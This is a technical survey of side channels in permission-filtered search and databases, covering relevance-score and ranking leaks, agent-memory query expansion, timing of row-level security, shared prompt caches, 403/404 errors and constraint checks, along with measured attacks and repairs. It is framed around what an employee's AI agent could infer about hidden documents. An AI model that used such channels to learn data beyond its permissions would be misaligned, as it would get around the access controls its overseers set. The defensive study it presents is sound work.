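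The logarithm makes small counts easier to infer than large ones. The first hidden document lowers the score by 0.41, but the forty-first by only 0.02. A tool that rounds its scores to one decimal place would therefore make it harder to infer the size of a large redundancy programme, but would still reveal that a plan exists.

Büttcher and Clarke (2005), in *A Security Model for Full-Text File System Search in Multi-User Environments*, first pointed out this leak. Of the five desktop search tools they examined, only Apple's Spotlight let ordinary users share an index. After each search, it removed files the user wasn't allowed to read from the results. They suspected that Spotlight had this leak but couldn't confirm it without knowing its ranking formula.

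Their standard for a safe search is close to noninterference and explicitly covers the order of the results.

BM25, the formula in the *onewayglass* demonstration, also depends on the length of hidden documents. In Büttcher and Clarke's version, the score for a one-word query is

log(*N*/df) × tf × (*k*₁ + 1) / (tf + *k*₁ × (1 − *b* + *b* × length/average length)),

usually with *k*₁ = 1.2 and *b* = 0.75. The average covers every document in the index. If the specification is of average length and contains the word once, everything after the logarithm comes to 1. If long hidden documents double the average, it rises to 1.26. The average length of hidden documents is rarely much of a secret, but a repair that corrects only the document frequency will leave this leak open.

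### Tests on live services

According to Wang and colleagues, nobody demonstrated an attack of this kind on a real service in the next 12 years. They first tested their own installations of Elasticsearch and the database MySQL, in which two customers shared an index. When one customer added a document containing a made-up word, the score of the other customer's document containing that word fell. In Elasticsearch, the score returned to its old value after they deleted the added document.

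The score fell even when the query included the access filter. Filtering before ranking therefore doesn't stop the leak if the scoring formula still uses statistics from the whole index. Five hosted search services had the same leak, while five other products didn't, apparently because they kept a separate index for each customer.

Large live services are harder to study because their formulas are secret and scores fluctuate as other customers add and delete files. The researchers didn't need the exact formula, though, because every formula they knew of gave common words less weight. The services also split their indexes into parts called shards, each with its own statistics, so a score reveals something only about documents in the same shard. The researchers found 191 shards at GitHub, which hosts software code.

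The researchers also tested Orchestrate.io, which stored data for apps, and Xen.do, which searched a user's email, cloud storage and other accounts together. To avoid spying on real customers, they created both the attacker's and the victim's accounts. In the word test, they put 50 long random words in a victim's document, kept another 50 as controls, and checked whether they could tell the two sets apart from the scores. They repeated this 50 times on GitHub. In a separate test, they estimated how many of the victim's documents contained a word.

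| | GitHub | Orchestrate.io | Xen.do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's words detected | 100% | 100% | Not reported |
| Control words wrongly detected | 0% | 0% | Not reported |
| Average error in document frequency | Under 1% | About 2.2% | Mostly within 1 document |
| Leak from order alone | Yes | No | Not reported |

The GitHub estimates covered words that appear in up to 999 documents and were typically off by one to four documents. The Xen.do figures are preliminary because slow indexing and a restricted trial account left the researchers with little data.

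The perfect results in the word test depended on using long random strings that appeared in nobody else's files, so any drop in relevance score had to come from the victim's files. Random strings of four or five characters nearly always appeared somewhere in a GitHub shard, and the false positive rate fell below 0.5% only at nine characters. On a service with millions of users, detecting an ordinary word reveals almost nothing about any one of them.

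The engineer's task is easier because the company has only 1,000 documents, all the hidden ones belong to it, and the engineer doesn't need to know which of them mentions redundancies. Scores in a small index should also fluctuate less. Even on GitHub, the score in one example drifted by only about 0.0003 over two hours, while a second document containing the same word lowered a score from 9.04 to 8.84.

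Xen.do responded by removing scores from its results. GitHub passed the report to Elastic, the company behind Elasticsearch, and Orchestrate.io's owner announced that the service would close in March 2017. The experiments are good evidence that the leak can persist despite the noise of a large service, but they are too old to show how GitHub's search works today.

### When the tool hides its scores

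Removing the scores doesn't always remove the leak, because document frequencies can also affect the order of the results. Hidden documents can change the order in a search for several words, but not in a one-word search with the simple formula, because every document's score then contains the same word weight.

Suppose the agent searches for "redundancy turbine". Of these two words, the pump specification contains only "redundancy" and a maintenance report contains only "turbine", once each. Three documents in the index contain "turbine", and the agent can read all three, so the maintenance report scores 6.52. If no hidden document contains "redundancy", the specification scores 7.21 and comes first. If three hidden documents contain it, the specification scores 6.30 and comes second. The agent doesn't see the scores, but it can tell from the order whether at least two hidden documents contain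 "redundancy".

One such comparison gives only a rough answer, but Büttcher and Clarke describe how a user could combine several to narrow the range. An agent could do this during ordinary work if it happened to run many similar searches, although it would need to know a lot about the documents it can read to interpret the results.

Wang and colleagues briefly tested the idea on GitHub's website, which showed results in order but without scores. They placed two of their own documents in the same shard as a victim's document. When they added a random word to the victim's document, their two documents swapped places. The same attack failed on Orchestrate.io, apparently because its formula weighted words differently depending on their order in the query. This is much less evidence than the score tests provide, but the GitHub result shows that hiding scores is not a complete fix.

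### Statistics that leave out private documents

Elasticsearch's document-level security restricts each user to certain documents in an index. The May 2025 version of Elastic's *Security limitations* says that these restrictions don't affect the global statistics used to compute relevance scores. It warns that users could still discover words that exist only in documents they can't open, and count how many of those documents contain a given word. Document-level security does disable some more direct routes to hidden words, such as search suggestions. But Elastic documents the scoring leak as a limitation of the product, so a company that relies on this feature shouldn't expect a routine update to fix it.

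When Wang and colleagues reported their findings, Elastic suggested giving each customer a separate index, but conceded that this could cost too much for large services. It also suggested turning off scoring where users didn't need it, or keeping sensitive words in fields that don't affect the ranking. That last measure requires the company to know in advance which words are sensitive, and an ordinary word can become sensitive later, as the engineering term "redundancy" does when a company plans layoffs.

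Büttcher and Clarke proposed calculating the statistics separately for each user, from the files that user may read. This gives the same scores as a private index without storing one. They built this method into their own search engine, Wumpus, and report that treating files as independent nearly eliminates the extra computing time. Wang and colleagues object that every shard of a large service would need to store access permissions, which takes a lot of space. They also note that a user with few documents may not have enough text for reliable word frequencies. Neither problem should matter much to a company with 1,000 documents where the user can read 600 of them.

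For large services, Wang and colleagues propose two cheaper repairs, both of which base the statistics only on public text:

- **Public-corpus frequencies** come from a separate collection of public documents. A word that doesn't appear there gets a document frequency of one.
- **Blind frequencies** come from the service's own index, but count only the documents that anyone may read.

In the researchers' tests, the first repair slowed searches by about 1%. Its table of frequencies for all of English Wikipedia, which then had 3.6 million documents, would take about 250 megabytes, small enough to keep in memory on each shard.

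Researchers tested result quality with 150 queries on about 530,000 documents. Human judges had already marked which documents were relevant to each query. The researchers replaced the collection's own word frequencies with those from the Enron emails, a public collection of about 540,000 messages from a bankrupt energy company. With TF-IDF, an average of 43% of the top five results were relevant under either set of frequencies. With BM25, the switch lowered the average from 44% to 43%.

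These losses in search quality are very small, but the test used only English prose from one collection. The researchers warn that the results may not apply to software code, and that a better search engine might lose more quality. Company documents could also be a problem, because a project's code name might appear in half the files but never in public text. The repair would then treat the name as an extremely rare word and give it too much weight.

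Blind frequencies could handle the code name better if enough documents that use it are open to all staff. They need no outside text, but the index has to record whether each document is public, so the storage grows with the number of documents. When a public document becomes private, the system also has to remove it from the counts. The researchers didn't measure the overhead of this version.

With either repair, adding the redundancy plan would not change the weight of "redundancy". The company would also have to take the total number of documents from public text, along with the average length if it uses BM25. The repairs cover only scores, so a tool that filters after ranking could still return empty slots.

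### Ranking by a private field

A search can also leak data when it ranks visible records by a field that the searcher isn't allowed to see. For example, a staff directory might hide employees' home towns but list people from a chosen town first. The hidden field belongs to a record that the searcher can already see, so changing the word statistics won't protect it.

*Rank-Based Inference Over Web Databases* (Rahman, Liu and colleagues, 2014) shows how search rankings on Renren, a Chinese social network, could reveal a home town that a user had hidden from everyone except friends. The researchers searched for the user's name from an account with Beijing as its home town, and the user ranked third. After they changed the account's home town to Shanghai, the user ranked first in the same search. This strongly suggested that the user came from Shanghai, and a few more queries could prove it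 under the researchers' assumptions about the ranking.

They didn't need to know the ranking formula, only that it met two conditions. If two records differ in one field, the record that matches the query in that field must rank higher. And if one record already ranks above another, changing the query to match the first record better must not reverse their order. Most sensible ranking formulas meet both conditions, which is why the method works on such different websites:

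| Website | Private field | Inferred | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renren | Home province | 75 of 76 users | 20 |
| Goodreads | US postal code | 53 of 53 users | 455 |
| Catch22Dating | Whether a match may have been married before | 61 of 120 users | 60 |

The researchers had no access to the websites' own data, so they couldn't fully check these answers. On Goodreads, a site for book reviews, they chose users who displayed their city and state, and every inferred postal code was in the displayed location. This confirms the general location but not the exact code. On Catch22Dating, many of the remaining users may have left the question blank.

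Offline tests provide a firmer check because the researchers knew the right answers. They used 500,000 anonymised profiles from the dating service eHarmony and their own ranking formula. A version of the attack that only searched, without adding fake profiles, inferred the chosen private field for more than 99% of a random sample of 100,000 profiles.

Rahman and colleagues suggest slowing attackers by requiring a puzzle before each search, checking new users' identities, or waiting before showing new accounts in results. They admit these measures inconvenience honest users. Puzzles and identity checks also make little sense for an agent that its company has already authorised.

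A staff directory can avoid revealing hidden data through its rankings by ranking people only by fields that the searcher may read. A dating website can't easily do this, because matching people by private preferences is much of its purpose. A company faces the same conflict if it wants an agent to use confidential performance ratings to find the best candidates for a project, because a more useful ranking reveals more about the ratings.

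### Query expansion in agent memory

Agents often store notes in a searchable memory for use in later tasks. *Entity-Collision* (Deng, 2026) describes a security audit of Engram, an open-source memory system in which several agents can share one store while keeping their notes private. The audit found that one agent's notes could affect the order of another's search results.

The cause was query expansion, which tries to improve a search by adding words to it. Engram ran the original query, looked for prominent names in the best results, added those names to the query and searched again. It checked permissions only at the end, so the names could come from notes that the searching agent wasn't allowed to read.

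In the paper's example, Alice has four notes. One mentions Apollo and another mentions Beta. Bob has 20 private notes about Apollo. When Alice searches for "notes", Engram finds Apollo in Bob's notes and changes her query to "notes apollo", which moves her Apollo note up one place. If Bob's notes are about Beta instead, her Beta note moves up. The order of Alice's own notes therefore reveals which project Bob is writing about, even though she never receives any of his text.

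Engram now removes notes the agent isn't allowed to read from the first set of results before looking for names. An agent with permission to read everything, such as an auditor, still gets names from the whole store. Deng wrote seven tests, which included four versions of Bob's notes. Four of the seven tests failed before the repair, and all passed afterwards.

The audit then found the document-frequency leak in the same feature. Engram added a name only if its rarity was at least 0.5. It calculated rarity as 1 − df/*N*, where df is the number of notes containing the name and *N* is the total number of notes. Apollo appeared in one of Alice's four notes, so its rarity should have been 0.75. But Engram counted everyone's notes, so after Bob added 50 about Apollo, the name appeared in 51 of 54 notes and its rarity fell to about 0.06, too low for Engram to use it.

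Deng closed this leak by counting only notes that the searching agent is allowed to read. In the tests, the incorrect rarity value didn't change the order of Alice's results, because the first repair had already removed Bob's notes from the search for names. The tests therefore don't show a second successful leak, but they do show a faulty calculation that could matter in other circumstances.

Searches without query expansion had a more basic problem. Engram took the best matches from all agents' notes, combined the keyword and vector rankings, and only then removed notes the searching agent wasn't allowed to read. When Alice searched, Bob's notes could therefore change the scores of her notes or, if enough of his matched well, leave her with no results. Engram now removes Bob's notes before combining the rankings and renumbers the remaining notes.

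Its keyword search still calculates BM25 from everyone's notes, so hidden notes can change the order of readable ones when a query contains several words, as the search for "redundancy turbine" showed. Renumbering preserves that order. Deng considers the shared calculation harmless because the combined ranking uses only each note's position in the keyword results, not its score, but hidden notes can affect the position too. The tests compared three versions of Bob's notes and found no effect on Alice's results, but they can't rule out an effect for other queries.

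The developer audited his own software using small, invented sets of notes, so the audit doesn't measure how often agents' memories leak in practice. It does show how many steps of a search need a permission check, since a check on the final results would not have flagged any of these searches.

### Vector search

There is little published evidence on ranking leaks in vector search. Its basic calculation is safer than TF-IDF because a document's score depends only on how close its own vector is to the query's. If the model that produces the vectors stays the same, adding the redundancy plan doesn't change the similarity between the pump specification and any query.

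Hidden documents can still affect the ranking when a tool combines vector similarity with keyword scores, as many do. Some of these tools first rescale the keyword scores so that the lowest candidate gets 0 and the highest gets 1. Suppose three readable documents have keyword scores of 1, 3 and 5. Rescaling changes these to 0, 0.5 and 1. If a hidden document with a score of 9 is also a candidate, the readable documents get 0, 0.25 and 0.5 instead. The gaps between them halve, so vector similarity has more influence on their order. Removing hidden documents before rescaling prevents this.

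An approximate vector index could also leak information about hidden documents through its structure. Such an index often links each document to its neighbours and follows the links to find close matches. Hidden documents may change these links, which can change which readable documents the search finds. This is plausible but untested in Engram, where Deng's three comparisons of Bob's notes covered only keyword search.

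The audit found one leak that depends on vectors, but it occurs when notes are saved, not when they are ranked. Engram discarded a new note if its vector was very similar to an existing note's, even if that note belonged to another agent. If Bob saved a note and then couldn't find it, he could infer that someone else had already written something similar. Engram now compares new notes only with those that the writer may read.

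Other research on vector search considers an attacker who can watch the server but can't read its encrypted data. Records that repeatedly appear together in results probably have related meanings, and *More Than You Expect!* (2026) studies what this attacker can infer from that. Its attack doesn't use scores or rankings. *Onyx* (2026) proposes a way to hide which parts of a disk a search reads, because the pattern of reads can reveal both the query and the documents. An agent that calls a search tool normally sees neither the disk nor other users' results, so these findings are of little use for judging what the engineer's agent could learn.

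## Response time and response size

Even if hidden documents don't affect the results or their order, they can affect how long a search takes. At Alder, the tool may spend extra time finding the redundancy plan, checking the engineer's permission and discarding the plan. Birch has no such plan, so the same search finishes sooner. Delay counts as part of the answer in the two-company test, so this tool fails it.

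### Work on hidden records

Many databases offer row-level security, which controls which rows each user may see. Suppose the engineer's agent looks up an employee number in a table of disciplinary cases. The database uses an index to find rows with that number, then applies the access rule to each one. If the employee has a hidden case, the database has to check the rule and drop the row, so it returns the same empty answer slightly later than it would if there were no case.

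In *RLS Side Channels*, Dar, Hershcovitch and Morrison (2023) measured this delay in two widely used databases, PostgreSQL and Microsoft's SQL Server, running on Amazon's cloud. Their test table held 2 million random patient records from five clinics, and each doctor could see only their own clinic's patients. In PostgreSQL, looking up a patient number took an average of 377 microseconds if no patient had that number and 890 microseconds if the patient belonged to another clinic.

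They then tried to work out which of 100 numbers belonged to real patients, repeating the test every three minutes for 24 hours while other programs used the database. With ten queries per number, they were right 99.8% of the time when querying from the same data-centre zone and 99.6% from another zone. Adding a condition on age revealed whether a hidden patient met it, so the queries leaked information about what a record contained as well as whether it existed. When many patients shared a value, the delay grew in proportion to their number.

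Bortz, Boneh and Nandy (2007) showed that a website's response time could reveal how many private photos a public gallery contained. Databases also respond faster when the data let them skip parts of a query, and adding noise to a count does not hide how long it took to compute. *Side-channel attacks on query-based data anonymization* describes how attackers could use these time differences to recover data with complete accuracy from systems such as Diffix.

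The delay can start several layers below the tool. *Prefix Siphoning* (2023) points out that a system's response time depends on the response time of its storage software, so a timing leak in that software can affect every application built on it.

### How many measurements it takes

A single response time also includes random delays from the network and other users' work. Let Δ be the difference that hidden data makes and σ the standard deviation of the random delay. As with noisy counts, averaging *n* independent measurements reduces the random part to σ/√*n*, which equals Δ when

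*n* = (σ/Δ)².

At that point, the difference is barely detectable. If the delays follow a normal distribution, an agent that already knows the two typical times needs about 11 times as many measurements to tell them apart with 95% accuracy. The table assumes a random delay of 1 millisecond.

| Difference | (σ/Δ)² | Measurements for 95% accuracy | Time at 20 queries a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 milliseconds | Under 1 | 1 | Under a day |
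| 0.5 milliseconds | 4 | 43 | 3 days |
| 18 microseconds | 3,086 | About 33,000 | Over 4 years |
| 0.1 microseconds | 100 million | About 1.1 billion | Over 100,000 years |

The second row is roughly the difference in PostgreSQL, and the third is the difference in SQL Server, which looks up the doctor's clinic while running the query instead of afterwards. Detecting the 1.8-microsecond difference in the *onewayglass* test would take over 3 million measurements.

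A response over a network can arrive very late but never earlier than the connection allows, so the fastest few responses are often more informative than the average. Dar and colleagues used the fastest of their ten responses.

The time it takes to check the access rule matters as much as the noise. Rasin, Herbick and colleagues, in *On Vulnerability of Access Control Restrictions to Timing Attacks* (2024), gave a PostgreSQL user access to only the health department's rows in a table of 148,654 San Francisco salary records. They compared response times for salary ranges that each returned five rows but made the database discard between 2 and 232 hidden ones. With a simple rule that compared department names, only one of six comparisons showed a statistically significant difference over 30 runs.

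They then added a 1-millisecond pause to the rule to imitate one that has to consult other tables. The average response time rose from 28 milliseconds with 2 hidden rows to 550 milliseconds with 232. From these times, they estimated that another range had 86 hidden rows, when it actually had 79.

These results are compatible with those of Dar and colleagues, whose rule looked up each doctor in a second table. Rasin and colleagues also cleared the database's memory before each run, so their queries took 15 to 22 milliseconds under the simple rule, and a few microseconds of checking were hard to detect. A company whose rules depend on an organisation chart should expect a larger leak than one that stores a department name in every row.

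Attackers who control their own network traffic can do much better than the table suggests. In *Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks* (2007), Crosby, Riedi and Wallach filtered out much of the noise and could measure events across the internet to within 15 to 100 microseconds. In *Timeless Timing Attacks* (2020), Van Goethem, Pöpper and colleagues sent two requests in one network packet and recorded which response came back first. Because both requests had the same network delay, they could detect a difference of 0.1 microseconds with about 40,000 pairs.

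Vanderlinden, Van Goethem and Vanhoef (2026), in *Time and Time Again*, instead used timestamps that servers attach to their network traffic. They detected differences 5 to 33 times smaller than ordinary timing could, and found that 88% of the web servers they tested were potentially vulnerable. An agent that can only fill in the arguments of a search tool can't use either method, but one that can run its own network code might be able to.

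### Timing someone else's search

In cross-site search, the observer is a website open in the victim's browser. It makes the browser send searches to another service where the victim is logged in. The website can't read the results, but it can measure how long they take to arrive. According to a blog post by sirdarckcat, Chris Evans reported an early version in 2009, in which searches for words in a private index took at least 40 milliseconds longer than searches for words that weren't in it.

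Gelernter and Herzberg (2015), in *Cross-Site Search Attacks*, turned this into a practical attack on Gmail. They asked 138 users to send an email containing a unique sentence, then timed 50 pairs of searches in each account, one for that sentence and one for a sentence that wasn't in the account. With ordinary searches, the attack missed the email more than half the time. They then wrote searches that made Gmail do much more work if it found a match, which increases Δ instead of reducing σ. With these searches, the attack missed the email 3% of the time and gave a false alarm 6.5% of the time.

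In another test, they looked for the first and last names of 78 students in a list of 2,000 common names. Their best method searched for many names at once and kept dividing the groups that seemed to contain a match. It found both names, with no wrong ones, in 82% of runs, and those runs averaged 40 seconds and 82 requests. With more measurements at each step, the success rate rose to 91% and the average time to 86 seconds.

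Google adopted countermeasures, as did Microsoft's Bing, which had a similar leak in its search history. *XS-Search*, part of XS-Leaks, an online guide to browser leaks, lists a cookie setting that can stop a browser from sending the victim's login with another website's requests. The setting doesn't help against the engineer's agent, which is already logged in with the engineer's permissions. The Gmail experiment is still relevant because it shows that a user who can write complex queries may be able to enlarge a difference that would otherwise be too small to see.

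### Timing new records

An agent that can add records can also learn about hidden ones from how long each addition takes. Databases keep an index in sorted order on pages that each hold a limited number of entries. Adding an entry to a full page takes longer because the database has to split the page in two. If an agent adds a series of values and detects a split sooner than expected, it can tell that hidden entries already occupied part of the page. The agent can gradually narrow down what those entries are by repeating this with other values.

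Futoransky, Saura and Waissbein (2007), in *The ND2DB attack*, tested this on MySQL. Insertions that split a page took 73 milliseconds on average, compared with 32 for other insertions. The attack recovered a hidden 64-bit number in 9 of 11 runs, usually in about 10 minutes and 13,000 insertions.

They ran the attack mainly on the database's own computer, though it also worked from another machine on the same local network. Faster disks make splits harder to detect, so the result may not hold on modern hardware. Wang and colleagues consider this leak much harder to exploit than ranking scores. The attack is also conspicuous because it requires 13,000 new records, far more than most office tasks do. A limit of 20 insertions a day would stretch it to almost two years.

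### Shared caches

A cache stores an answer so the system can return it faster next time. Suppose the head of personnel searches for "redundancy programme", and the company's tool caches the ranked list before removing the documents each user isn't allowed to see. If the engineer's agent runs the same search a minute later and gets an unusually fast response, it can infer that somebody else recently asked about redundancies. The fact that a colleague ran this search may be as sensitive as the redundancy plan itself.

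Companies that sell access to language models use a similar shortcut called prompt caching. They save the calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them for later prompts that begin the same way, so the reply starts sooner. When customers share a cache, one customer can time replies to test whether another recently sent a prompt with a particular beginning. The customer running the test has to guess that beginning correctly, which is easy for a standard form but hard for a freely written message. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues found seven providers, including OpenAI, that shared these caches between all their customers.

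Giving each user a separate cache prevents leaks between users, but the system repeats work it could have shared. The engineer's company could instead let people with identical permissions share a cache. That would keep the personnel department's searches from affecting the engineer's response times, though engineers could still detect one another's searches.

### What response sizes reveal

Companies sometimes encrypt a database before storing it on another company's server. The host company can't read the records, but it may see how many the server returns for each query. Suppose employees are in three pay grades and users search for ranges of grades. The six possible ranges return 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 10 records. The only arrangement that fits is 2, 5 and 3 employees in the three grades, in that order or reversed, so the host can work out the distribution of pay without decrypting anything.

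Kellaris, Kollios and colleagues, in *Generic Attacks on Secure Outsourced Databases* (2016), showed how to do this on a larger scale. A field with *N* possible values has roughly *N*²/2 ranges. If users choose among them uniformly at random, the server has to measure frequencies to within about 1/*N*², which by the averaging rule takes on the order of *N*⁴ queries. The attack reconstructed every real dataset they tried, but a 256-point pay scale would need about 4 billion queries.

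Kellaris and colleagues assume that queries are uniform but acknowledge that real ones aren't. Grubbs, Lacharité and colleagues removed that assumption in *Pump up the Volume* (2018), with attacks that use only response sizes and work on large databases.

In *Revisiting Leakage Abuse Attacks* (2020), Blackstone, Kamara and Moataz were more sceptical about related attacks that try to identify the words in encrypted searches. Some well-known attacks worked only if the server already knew at least 75% of the documents. In realistic settings, they found that attacks recovered a reasonable share of queries only when people searched for common words on systems that reveal which documents match and how large they are. This doesn't contradict the results for attacks that use range queries, which recover records and need no prior knowledge of the data.

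Encrypted chatbot traffic similarly leaks information to someone watching the network. Many chatbots send a reply a few words at a time, so the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets reflect the text. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or used these patterns to identify conversations on a chosen topic, such as money laundering, across 28 language models. For many models, they found 5% to 20% of such conversations without a false alarm, even when only one in 10,000 was on that topic.

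In all these cases, the observer is the server or someone on the network. The engineer's agent reads its own results in plain text, so it learns nothing more from their size unless the tool uses hidden records to pad or measure them.

### Whether an agent notices

None of these experiments used a language-model agent. The researchers wrote programs that used precise clocks, whereas a model receives only the text that its software gives it. If that text contains no times, the model can't distinguish a response that took 1 millisecond from one that took 10 seconds.

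Agent software can easily expose timing information by accident. It may attach a timestamp to each tool call, or pass on a search engine's own report of how long a query took. That report is more dangerous than timing the call from outside, because it excludes network delay. If the software sets a time limit, a long delay also produces a visible error. If it runs two searches at once and adds each result as it arrives, the order of the results reveals which search was faster.

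An agent that can run code may be able to time its own tool calls, and the engineer can time them with a stopwatch. A model that sees only an occasional timestamp is unlikely to discover a half-millisecond difference by chance. Differences of several seconds, or a search that always times out for one topic, are much easier to notice.

### Hiding the difference

The easiest measure for agents is to remove timing figures from tool results and return parallel results in a fixed order. This protects against a model that only reads text, but not against its user or any code it runs.

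A constant-time answer takes equally long whatever the hidden data are. Dar and colleagues modified PostgreSQL so that when a lookup finds nothing, the database still applies the access rule to a neighbouring row and discards the result. This cut the difference in response time between hidden and non-existent records to less than 0.1 microseconds. The change slows only lookups that find nothing, so the database lost less than 10% of its capacity when these made up less than a tenth of all lookups. It lost much more when such lookups were common and the access rule was slow.

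This repair works only for fields where each value appears at most once, such as an employee number. A search for a job title might match one hidden row or 10,000, so every search would have to take as long as the slowest. Dar and colleagues recommend against relying on row-level security for such fields where privacy is important.

Applying the access rule before the search avoids the problem, but it can be slow. Dar and colleagues calculate that checking 20 million rows at 200 microseconds each would take more than an hour. The engineer's company has only 1,000 documents, so the same check would take a fifth of a second. The delay would still depend on the total number of documents, but not on whether any hidden ones matched the query.

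A random delay is a weak defence because an agent can average it out over many measurements. If the noise is ten times larger, the agent needs 100 times as many measurements, but everyone's searches become slower. Holding every answer until a fixed time, such as one second after the request, works better. PostgreSQL lookups of 377 and 890 microseconds would then look the same, although a search that took longer than a second would still stand out. People might find the wait annoying, but an agent often spends several seconds choosing its next step anyway.

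Fixed-size responses use dummy records or blank data to hide a result's true size from the server and the network. They use more bandwidth, and if one result is very large, the system must either pad every response to that size or let the large one stand out. Designs that hide the number of records also handle changing data poorly because they must rebuild their structures after updates, as Dar and colleagues note. A company concerned only about the engineer's agent has little reason to use fixed-size responses.

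## Refusals, error messages and constraint checks

A tool can reveal hidden data by the way it refuses a request. Suppose the engineer's agent asks the document store for a file named "redundancy plan". The store replies "permission denied" at Alder, which has the file, and "not found" at Birch, which doesn't. The agent can tell which company it is in, even though it has received no text, count or ranking.

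### "Permission denied" and "not found"

Web services report the outcome of each request with a three-digit status code. Code 403 means that the server refused the request, and 404 means that it found nothing at that address. A 403 for a specific file usually confirms that the file exists.

The HTTP standard, RFC 9110 (2022), allows a server to hide a forbidden file by answering 404 instead of 403. Its definition of 404, which Parlov's documentation quotes, covers a server that "is not willing to disclose that one exists". Under Queensland Government's *HTTP status references*, the government's websites should return 403 if the user may know that a restricted page exists, and 404 if not. Some products leave the choice to the customer. According to *Hide Existence of Unauthorized Resources*, JFrog's software platform by default reveals that protected files exist, and an administrator has to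 change a setting to hide them.

GitHub returns a 404 error for private repositories, the folders in which its customers keep code, to avoid confirming that they exist. This makes errors harder for honest users to diagnose. GitHub's *Troubleshooting the REST API* lists many things to check after a 404 for something the user knows is there, including whether the access token has expired, lacks a permission or belongs to the wrong owner, and whether the address ends in an extra slash. *The "Failed to create GitHub repository. Not Found" error is not informative*, a bug report from the game engine maker Unity, describes users who tried to create a repository with a token that lacked permission. The message "Not Found" made little sense to them because they were creating something new.

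In *Unreal Engine 4 and Linux*, a forum thread about another game engine, users were puzzled by a link to the engine's code that returned a 404 because they hadn't logged in to GitHub. One suggested that GitHub should ask visitors to log in first. Another objected that if private and non-existent repositories gave different responses, people could find private ones by guessing names. GitHub could address both concerns by showing the same login page in either case, so that visitors couldn't tell from it whether a repository exists.

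An agent may handle a 404 worse than a person would. If it takes the code literally, it will tell the engineer that a document doesn't exist, and the engineer won't think to request access. It may also try a dozen variations of the address, which looks like an attack.

A single message for both cases avoids most of this: "This document does not exist or you do not have access to it. To request access, contact the records office." The tool would return it for both Alder and Birch. The tool could also list the permissions that this type of request needs, as GitHub does in some replies, provided the list doesn't depend on which document the agent named. The records office has to be equally careful. If it declines requests for real documents but answers "we have no such file" when a document doesn't exist, the engineer can learn from its emails which documents exist, even though the tool concealed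 this.

Replies about hidden and non-existent records also have to match in length and response time. In PostgreSQL tests by Dar and colleagues, queries for hidden and non-existent patients returned the same empty answer but took different amounts of time.

### What writing can reveal

Suppose a team leader's agent can open disciplinary cases but can read only those the team leader opened. The database allows one open case per employee. The agent tries to open a case for employee 2071 and gets an error because that employee already has one. The agent has done nothing improper, but it now knows that another manager has opened a case against the employee.

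The error comes from a uniqueness constraint, a rule that no two rows may share a value in a given column. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* says that uniqueness checks always bypass row-level security, as do checks on foreign keys, which link a row in one table to a row in another. The manual warns designers about leaks through both, which it calls covert channels, although nobody is deliberately sending anything. Web services have similar errors. For example, GitHub has an error code for requests that reuse a value that must be unique, such as a label name.

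PostgreSQL reveals less about hidden rows when a user tries to edit a row than when they add one. If a user tries to edit a row that the access rules block, it reports that it changed zero rows, just as it would if the row didn't exist. It can do this because leaving a row unchanged does no harm. But if it ignored hidden rows when a user added a new one, the table could end up with two rows that have the same supposedly unique value.

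Foreign keys create the same conflict. Suppose an agent tries to delete an old project code that it can read, but a hidden case refers to that code. *How should row-security affects ON UPDATE RESTRICT / CASCADE*, a discussion among PostgreSQL's developers, identifies only two outcomes. The database can refuse the deletion, which reveals that a hidden row refers to the code, or it can delete the code and leave the hidden row pointing at nothing. One participant voted to protect the links, arguing that they are more fundamental than any user's access rules. Ringer (2013), who started the discussion, found that another vendor's database also ignored row security in these checks, which let users probe for hidden data but kept the links consistent.

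A foreign key can also leak data when an insert succeeds. If an agent adds a row that refers to case 1043 and the database accepts it, the agent learns that case 1043 exists.

The developers' design notes on the PostgreSQL wiki, *Row-security*, recommend using synthetic keys, which have no meaning outside the database, or avoiding foreign keys between protected tables. An earlier thread, *SE-PostgreSQL and row level security*, gives the example of a court that has to hide the title of a case. If the title is also the key, anyone who can add a case can test a guess at the title. Using a random number as the key prevents this, because a correct guess would reveal nothing about the title.

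This advice covers only keys. Lane pointed out in the same thread that any uniqueness constraint may leak information to a user who can add or change rows. Giving each disciplinary case a random number doesn't help if the company still wants to allow only one open case per employee, because the database has to compare employee numbers to enforce that limit. The company could require uniqueness only within each manager's own cases, so that an agent's entry can collide only with cases the agent can already read, but two managers could then open cases against the same person. False cover records also require the database to allow duplicates.

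These leaks are slow to exploit because each attempt tests one value, and a wrong guess usually creates a record that somebody may notice. But an agent that files records all day will run into these errors without trying, and it will probably pass them on to its user as helpful explanations.

### Errors inside a query

An agent that can only read may also trigger revealing errors if it writes its own database queries. Suppose a query's condition divides by a salary minus 92,000. If the database tests this condition on a hidden row with a salary of exactly 92,000, the division by zero causes an error, even though the database would never have returned the row. A function that quotes the offending value in its error message is worse, because the agent doesn't have to guess the value first.

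As a defence, PostgreSQL applies the access rule to each row before any condition from the user's query. It makes an exception for leakproof functions, which PostgreSQL's *CREATE FUNCTION* defines as having no side effects and revealing nothing about their inputs except through their return value. A function that fails on only some inputs doesn't qualify. Only a superuser, the most powerful kind of database account, can mark a function as leakproof, because the database doesn't check that the label is correct.

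The exception exists for speed. A simple test of whether two numbers are equal is leakproof, so PostgreSQL can use an index to find the matching rows and apply the access rule only to those. Without the exception, the database may have to check the rule on every row in the table. In *Per-role disabling of LEAKPROOF requirements for row-level security*, a user who had adopted row-level security called the leakproof status of built-in functions the hardest part of the change. The proposal to lift the leakproof requirement for chosen accounts might suit a trusted reporting program, but it is least suitable for an agent that writes its own queries.

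The definition also leaves out running time. In *leakproof* (2012), Jeff Janes asked PostgreSQL's developers about a function that takes unusually long for one combination of inputs. They replied that they had decided to "largely ignore such cases". That was a practical decision, but it means a leakproof function may still leak data through its running time. Dar and colleagues' timing attack used the gap left by the exception.

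### The statistics leak

Before a database runs a query, a component called the planner chooses the fastest way to run it. PostgreSQL's planner uses statistics about each column, including its most common values and a histogram, both of which contain values sampled from the column. The planner can test a condition on these stored values to estimate how many rows will match.

Until May 2019, PostgreSQL's query planner used stored column values to estimate how many rows a query would match, without considering row-level security. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-10130*, an attacker could exploit this to read a column's most common values, including values from hidden rows. The attacker needed permission to query the column, which users of a table with row-level security normally have. A query condition that revealed its inputs, for instance in an error message, could expose the stored values while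 the planner was making its estimate, before the access rule was applied.

The design notes for row-level security discounted the risk from these statistics in most settings because only a superuser could read the statistics table directly. The notes did not account for the planner, which reads the table when planning any user's query.

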